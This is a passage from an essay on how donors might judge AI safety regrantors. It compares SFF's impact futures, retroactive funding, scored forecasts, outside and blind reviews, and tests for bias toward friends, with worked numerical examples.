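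1. Alice recommends $50,000 for an organisation called the Beta Institute. SFF pays it, and her budget falls to $150,000. SFF also records an impact future, an entry that will later put something back into her budget.
2. In the next S-Process round, the recommenders value the Beta Institute along with the other applicants. If Alice is one of them, the software removes her valuations.
3. The software works out what the first $50,000 for the Beta Institute is worth, on a scale where the most valuable dollar Jaan Tallinn gives in the round counts as $1. Suppose it comes to $33,000, or 66 cents per dollar.
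4. Tallinn decides how much budget to hand back to all the speculators together. Suppose he chooses three times the combined value of the grants under review.
5. Alice gets back 3 × $33,000, or $99,000, which brings her budget to $249,000.

If v is the value of her grant from step 3, V is the total value of all the speculation grants under review and B is the amount Tallinn hands back, then

new budget = old budget − grant + B × v / V

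In this example B is three times V, so any grant worth more than 33 cents per dollar makes a budget grow. If Tallinn had chosen 1.2 times instead, Alice would have got back $39,600 and finished with $189,600 for the same grant. A growing budget is therefore evidence of skill only when compared with other speculators' budgets in the same round. The average budget rose from about $200,000 when the Survival and Flourishing Fund started the programme in 2022 to $500,000 in 2025, which must partly reflect Tallinn's willingness to spend more.

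The feedback is quick by the standards of research. For the main round of 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund let speculators make grants until 6 May and planned to announce its recommendations in September. A speculator who made a grant just before the deadline could expect a verdict in about five months. Any grant made after it would have to wait for the following round.

After five months, though, the Beta Institute may have little to show. The recommenders are mostly judging whether it deserves money now, which is close to the question Alice answered. Impact futures therefore provide her with a second opinion on the organisation's promise, long before anyone could judge its results.

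The formula also has no term for speed, although speed is the reason for having speculators. Alice earns the same for a grant that saves a project in January as for one she makes in May, after seeing who else applied. The early grant even puts her at a disadvantage, because it ties up that part of her budget for longer.

### Predicting the judges

A speculator who wants a bigger budget has an incentive to fund whatever the next recommenders will like. This is useful to Tallinn if he trusts the recommenders more than the speculators, but less so if both groups have the same blind spots.

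The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) recommenders and speculators overlap a good deal. SFF named nine of its twelve recommenders for 2025, and five of the nine, including Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, are also on its list of speculators. The software stops Soares from valuing his own speculation grants, but he and Mowshowitz can still value each other's. They may well know whose grants they are valuing, since SFF expects speculators to tell one another their decisions. When recommenders approve of a speculator's grant to a well-liked colleague, they may like the colleague for the same reasons the speculator does, though none of this is evidence of favours.

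The safest way to please them is to pick organisations they already admire. In 2025, SecureBio received a $20,000 speculation grant and was then recommended for $754,000, and PIBBSS received $20,000 and was then recommended for $1,014,000. The first $20,000 for such an organisation will probably score well, and Alice would need no special insight to recommend it. Of the 88 entries on SFF's list of recommendations, 82 had received speculation grants. Twenty of those grants were for $20,000 or less, and eight of the twenty went to applicants SFF later recommended for more than $300,000.

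An innocent explanation for these small grants is that an applicant needs a speculation grant to be guaranteed a place in the round, so a speculator may have given $20,000 to secure that place. But then the same grant both funds a project and admits it to the round, so SFF can't easily tell from a speculator's budget whether they are good at finding neglected projects or at admitting obvious ones.

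SFF says Alice can spend some or all of her budget on things the S-Process is unlikely to value, but her budget will probably shrink if she does. A speculator who is right about something the recommenders won't appreciate for ten years could lose most of her influence in two or three rounds.

When the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced the programme on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked about a more worrying incentive that would arise if the value of a grant could not fall below zero. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of looking far better than everything else in the round, but is so likely to cause accidental harm that it is bad on balance. A speculator who funds it takes most of the budget that Tallinn hands back if it looks brilliant, but loses only what they spent if it turns out badly.

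This incentive could be strong. Suppose a round has 20 grants of $50,000 and Tallinn hands back $1m in total. If the risky project turns out to be 100 times as valuable as each of the others, it makes up 84% of the round's total value (100/119), so its backer gets $840,000. A 10% chance of that is worth $84,000 on average, for a stake of $50,000. SFF's published rule doesn't specify whether a value can be negative. Even if it can't, SFF describes the whole procedure as non-binding, so it could refuse to reward such a grant.

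### The applications that judges rarely see

Speculators can also reject good projects by mistake, and impact futures barely measure these errors. Recommenders have to look at every application but need to review only those with a speculation grant. They can add an application that lacks one, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls whitelisting, but this is rare. According to SFF, over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant.

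If all 40 or so speculators pass over a good applicant, the people who judge the speculators will probably never study that applicant, and the speculators' budgets will stay the same. Applicants whom none of the speculators know are most at risk of this, and a shared bias towards acquaintances would be hardest to detect in these cases.

SFF could check whether speculators reject good applications by sending a random sample of the rejected ones into each round. If recommenders wanted to fund two out of ten, that would suggest about a fifth of the rejections were mistakes, although ten is a small sample. The recommenders would need to review these applications without knowing that speculators had rejected them.

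The published results show only some of the opposite mistakes. In 2025, seven listed grantees had each received more in speculation grants than the round then recommended for them, with a total excess of $590,000. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, had received $235,000 and got a recommendation of $85,000. But SFF lists only applicants that it recommended for some funding. An organisation that a speculator funded and the recommenders then valued at nothing would not appear, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the list. SFF also doesn't publish how each speculator's budget has changed, so other donors who want to follow the best speculators can't find out who they are.

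A newer platform built on the same technology is more open with its donors. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* says that funders can see evaluators' records, all the applications and almost all of the evaluations before committing any money. A funder can therefore see what an evaluator thought of projects that got nothing. But evaluators' pay depends on how much money funders assign to them, which gives them a reason to impress funders, who may not be good judges of evaluators.

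### Paying for results afterwards

Retroactive funding delays judgment until the research has produced results. It can use impact certificates, which work like shares in a charitable project. Suppose a researcher needs $10,000 and sells half of a certificate to an investor for that amount. Two years later, a donor decides that the finished work was worth $60,000 and buys the whole certificate. The investor and the researcher each get $30,000. Investors who pick projects well make money and can back more of them, while those who pick badly run out of money.

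Impact futures are a related scheme in which winnings can only be spent on further grants. *Speculation grants x hypercerts*, an undated draft, works out how SFF could issue actual certificates to its speculators. In one version, a speculator holds a certificate for the decision to fund a project. In another, they hold a share in the project's own work. The first seems better for judging regrantors, because it could in principle pay more for spotting a promising grantee early than for backing one who already has many funders. But the buyer would have to estimate what the regrantor's decision changed, which is the hardest thing to know about a grant.

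The blogger Scott Alexander tried impact certificates in 2023 with a $20,000 round for forecasting projects. Rachel Weinberg had built the website for that round. It tested how the certificates worked more than it tested anyone's judgment, because the sums were tiny and the projects short.

Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, has paid for past results on a much larger scale, though without certificates. In its first round, in 2021, it gave $1m to 58 projects that had already been useful to Ethereum. In its third round it paid 501 projects, far more than its voters could examine properly. In 2024 it asked voters to choose which measures of usage should count, and in 2025 it asked them to choose between scoring formulas.

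This is a bit discouraging for regranting, because someone has to decide what the work was worth even after it is finished. Optimism did so by counting things like use of the software. Downloads might be an adequate measure for Neuronpedia's tools, but we would learn very little from them about the value of a theory of developmental interpretability.

Long waits also make certificates expensive. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year needs $13,300 after three years for every $10,000 invested, but $25,900 after ten. Either the final buyer pays more for slow research or investors avoid it. Investors also have to believe that the buyer will still have money in ten years. *AI safety prizes*, a 2026 post about another way to pay for results, advises anyone who launches a prize to use a funding vehicle with a very low risk of bankruptcy. Grantees of the FTX Future Fund faced this risk when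 FTX went bankrupt. The post also concedes that a prize doesn't necessarily cause the work that wins it. Certificates can likewise reward work that would have happened anyway.

The commenter who worried about SFF's rule had the same worry about impact certificates in general. A certificate for a harmful project is worthless, but its holder doesn't owe anyone compensation, which is a serious flaw when the research could speed up dangerous AI.

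### Scoring forecasts

A regrantor can instead write down what they expect from a grant, with probabilities, and wait for the date to arrive. Suppose Alice says there is a 70% chance that a grantee will publish a paper within a year. The usual way to score this is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so Alice scores 0.09 if the paper appears and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

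Open Philanthropy's staff have made forecasts like this for years when they investigate grants. Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are our predictions?*, analysed 743 of them that had come due. The staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning things they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, but they were overconfident when they claimed to be at least 90% sure. Their Brier score was 0.217, only somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. A person who only ever said 68% or 32%, and was right 68% of the time, would score about the same.

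This is a modest result for professional grantmakers, though harder questions produce worse scores and nobody gave anyone else a comparable test. Prieto thought most of the staff's advantage came from good calibration, and that they had more room to improve at telling likely events from unlikely ones. That second ability matters more to a donor, because a regrantor who gives every project a 40% chance may be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in choosing between them.

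Scoring forecasts provides more data than counting hits, because a single grant can carry four or five forecasts and an ordinary grant provides as much data as a spectacular one. A regrantor with 15 grants might have 60 scored forecasts within two years, while those grants would probably include one or two hits at most. The 60 forecasts would not all be independent, since a grantee who loses interest will miss every milestone.

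But forecasts that can be scored soon tend to be about things that don't matter much. About half of the forecasts in Prieto's data covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more. Thomas Larsen could predict whether the researcher building world-models will finish a given step, but the donor wants to know whether the whole approach will work. A forecast that the approach has a 2% chance of working will almost certainly get an excellent score, but the donor will learn nothing from it.

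Regrantors can also easily cheat on forecasts. They can pick safe questions, word them loosely or help the grantee achieve the predicted result. Open Philanthropy's staff mostly scored their own forecasts, and even honest people can interpret their own predictions generously. A platform could reduce these problems by writing the questions itself and having someone else judge the outcomes.

FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI, published forecasts in 2026 of the effects of AI safety grants, including support for Timaeus. One question counts adoption of the work only by researchers who have no affiliation with the grantee. This is a good rule, because otherwise colleagues could satisfy the forecast by adopting each other's work. The rule also led FutureSearch to expect fewer qualifying cases. These forecasts are too new to have a track record.

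AI could make the method much cheaper. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) quotes a commenter who considers AIs already "superhuman at forecasting". If that is right, a platform could give an AI model the public proposal and have it forecast the same milestones as the regrantor. A regrantor who beats the model on friends' projects probably knows something useful about those friends, while one who does worse because they are too hopeful is probably biased.

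People could also bet on the conduct of grantmakers. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, suggests prediction markets on whether each of Lightcone Commons' evaluators will fail to declare a conflict of interest that later turns out to be important. This might prompt evaluators to declare more conflicts. But someone would have to decide which conflicts were important, and publishing the odds that a named person will fail to declare one could do harm even if that person had nothing to hide.

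### Asking an outsider to review old grants

In 2021, Nuño Sempere tried to find out what had become of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from 2018 and 2019. His review, *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?*, relied largely on public information.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
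| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 17 grants he could judge, 11 (65%) did at least as well as expected, which is respectable for a fund that meant to take risks. But he could find very little about six other grants, which accounted for more than a third of the money. Counting those, the rate could be anywhere from 48%, if all six failed, to 74%, if all six succeeded.

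Sempere's review is more informative than a list of a funder's favourites because it includes the failures and the blanks, but it is a limited measure of judgment. "As expected" depends on what the reviewer thinks a reasonable person would have expected, and a fund that expects little can easily do well. Two or three years is also a short time in which to judge research, and we can't learn much about any one committee member from 23 grants made by the whole committee.

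Sempere also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of his own perceived conflict of interest. In a small field, people who know enough to review a portfolio tend to know the people in it. Two years later, Manifund made him a regrantor. There was nothing wrong with that, but it shows how quickly a capable outside reviewer can become an insider.

A reviewer from further outside the field would have fewer ties to it but would need more help understanding the research. Young would like donors to pay for "semi adversarial" investigations of funders such as SFF, Coefficient Giving and Lightcone Commons, and would welcome applications from investigative journalists. A journalist could find out whether a grantee did the work and whether the regrantor had an undisclosed stake, but someone else would have to judge the quality of the mathematics.

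A review seems affordable. If a reviewer spent five hours on each of 30 grants, at a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, the review would cost $15,000, about as much as one average Manifund regrant. Claude would be cheaper, but Manifund used it to pick out the best grants. An AI reviewer would be more useful if, like Sempere, it went through every grant and also reported when there was nothing to find.

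Reviews of this kind provide little information about grants that nobody made. In the discussion under Young's post, Austin Chen wrote that the major errors of the FTX Future Fund's regranting were probably errors of omission. If so, a reviewer who inspects only the portfolio will miss those errors, and needs to see the rejected applications as well.

### Reading the reasons without knowing the result

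Reviewers tend to think better of a decision when it has turned out well. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* by describing decisions, including medical ones, to students. The students rated the same medical decision more highly when the patient did well, even though the doctor had known the same facts in both cases. A review of the Timaeus grant after Resolution's $160m would be open to the same error.

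The remedy is to show reviewers only what the regrantor had at the time, meaning the proposal, the write-up and perhaps some references. They can then say whether they would have made the grant, whether the amount was sensible and which risks the regrantor missed. The platform should mix in projects that regrantors turned down, so reviewers can't assume that every project was funded.

Larsen's write-up for the world-models project should do well in a test like this, because a reviewer can already agree or disagree with each of his reasons for funding work he expected to fail. No other method is as fair to research that may not show results until 2030.

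Blinding is difficult because almost everyone qualified to review the Timaeus grant already knows what happened to Timaeus. Reviewers could judge obscure or very recent grants, whose outcomes they are less likely to know. An AI model whose training ended before the grant would have no information about the outcome, but it would also lack anything the regrantor had recently learned.

A write-up may also be a poor guide to the real reasons for a grant. Evan Hubinger knew Jesse Hoogland's work from months of mentoring, and little of that fits into a few paragraphs. A regrantor with good private knowledge and a terse style will look worse than a fluent one who knows less. Some regrantors will spend more time on the prose once they realise that readers will grade their write-ups.

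Reviewers also disagree about what was a good bet, even without considering the outcome. Braun (2026) complained in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that jobs and funding discourage ambitious AI safety research, and praised people who had tried ambitious ideas that didn't work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that he wished Braun had praised only directions that were worth pursuing given what people knew beforehand. He thought the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work met that standard, but that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers, had probably been bad for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead.

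A reviewer who is sceptical of interpretability research might mark down many of Neel Nanda's grants, while a reviewer from Nanda's team might mark them up. Each grant therefore needs at least two reviewers who disagree about which research is promising. If even the sceptic thinks a regrantor chose well among interpretability projects, that is quite strong evidence that they did.

### Grants to friends and grants to strangers

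None of these methods directly tests for favouritism. The obvious test is to compare how a regrantor's grants to close contacts did with how their grants to strangers did. If the close contacts' projects did worse, the regrantor probably held them to a lower standard.

The reverse doesn't follow, as the earlier model of good and weak projects shows. Suppose again that half of all proposals are good, and that one regrantor judges friends' proposals as the biased friend did and strangers' proposals as the stranger did.

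| The regrantor's grants | Share that turn out good |
|---|---|
| To friends, with a bias of 2 points | 76% |
| To strangers | 77% |
| To friends, if there were no bias | 93% |

Here the regrantor's extra knowledge hides the bias. The friends do almost exactly as well as the strangers, so a donor who compared them would wrongly conclude that the regrantor was fair. The donor could have had a success rate of 93% on friends' projects.

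A reviewer could see the bias if the regrantor recorded a rating for each project when deciding whether to fund it. Among projects that this regrantor rates at 12 points, half of the friends' projects would turn out good, compared with 68% of the strangers'. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the reviewer would need about 90 projects with that rating from each group. Ryan Kidd's 38 grants are far too few. Pooling all regrantors' grants would help, but would reveal only their average bias.

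Forecasts could replace ratings and would produce more data. Suppose a regrantor gives a set of milestones an 80% chance each of being met. If strangers meet 80% of theirs but friends meet only 60%, the regrantor is too optimistic about friends. This comparison would come close to measuring the bias, for which earlier sections use made-up numbers.

The comparison needs four sorts of data:

- how well the regrantor knew every applicant, including those who got nothing
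- the regrantor's rating or forecast at the time
- the projects they turned down, and why
- an outcome that somebody else judged by the same standard for friends and strangers

Public records contain only part of this. Manifund's write-ups have no place for a numerical rating, and some don't answer the question about conflicts. Some unfunded projects appear on Manifund's site, but there is no record when a regrantor turns down a friend in private. SFF's records show even less, because they don't connect speculators with grants. Manifund's *Trace* gathers AI safety grants from public sources into one database, which would help a researcher find out what else a grantee received, but not who the grantee lives with.

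An outsider could identify some ties from joint papers, past employers and lists of MATS scholars. That would catch students and colleagues but miss friends, housemates and partners, whom a donor might worry about most. Manifund could learn much more by asking regrantors to state privately, on a scale from stranger to close friend, how well they know each applicant they seriously consider. It could also ask them for one rating and two or three forecasts. All of this might take five minutes per project, and within a few years Manifund would have data that no AI safety funder seems to have now.

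### Choosing a method

| Method | Wait for an answer | Cost | Easiest way to game it | Fairness to slow research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact futures | Five months to over a year | Low if a round is running anyway | Fund the judges' favourites | Good only if the judges value it |
| Retroactive funding | Until results appear | High, since buyers must reward risk and waiting | Bet on projects that could do harm | Poor |
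| Scored forecasts | Mostly one or two years | Minutes per forecast, plus settling | Choose easy questions | Fair if the milestones mean something |
| Outside review | Two years or more | Hours per grant | Steer the reviewer to good grants | Poor if it comes early |
| Blind review of reasons | None | An hour or two per grant | Write persuasively | Good |
| Friends against strangers | Years | Low per grant, but needs many grants | Hide ties | Depends on the measure of outcome |

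For a small programme, blind review and scored forecasts look like the best value. Each makes up for the other's main weakness. A persuasive write-up can sway a reviewer but doesn't help a grantee meet a milestone, and a regrantor who forecasts only trivial things will look evasive to a careful reader. Impact futures suit SFF because it already pays a panel to value the same organisations. Manifund would have to create one.

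The amount of checking should also depend on how much money is involved. It would be silly to spend $5,000 assessing a regrantor who has a budget of $50,000 and mostly makes grants of a few thousand dollars. A platform could review a few randomly chosen grants by every regrantor, and all grants of $50,000 or more. Manifund's 2025 cycle had only ten grants that large.
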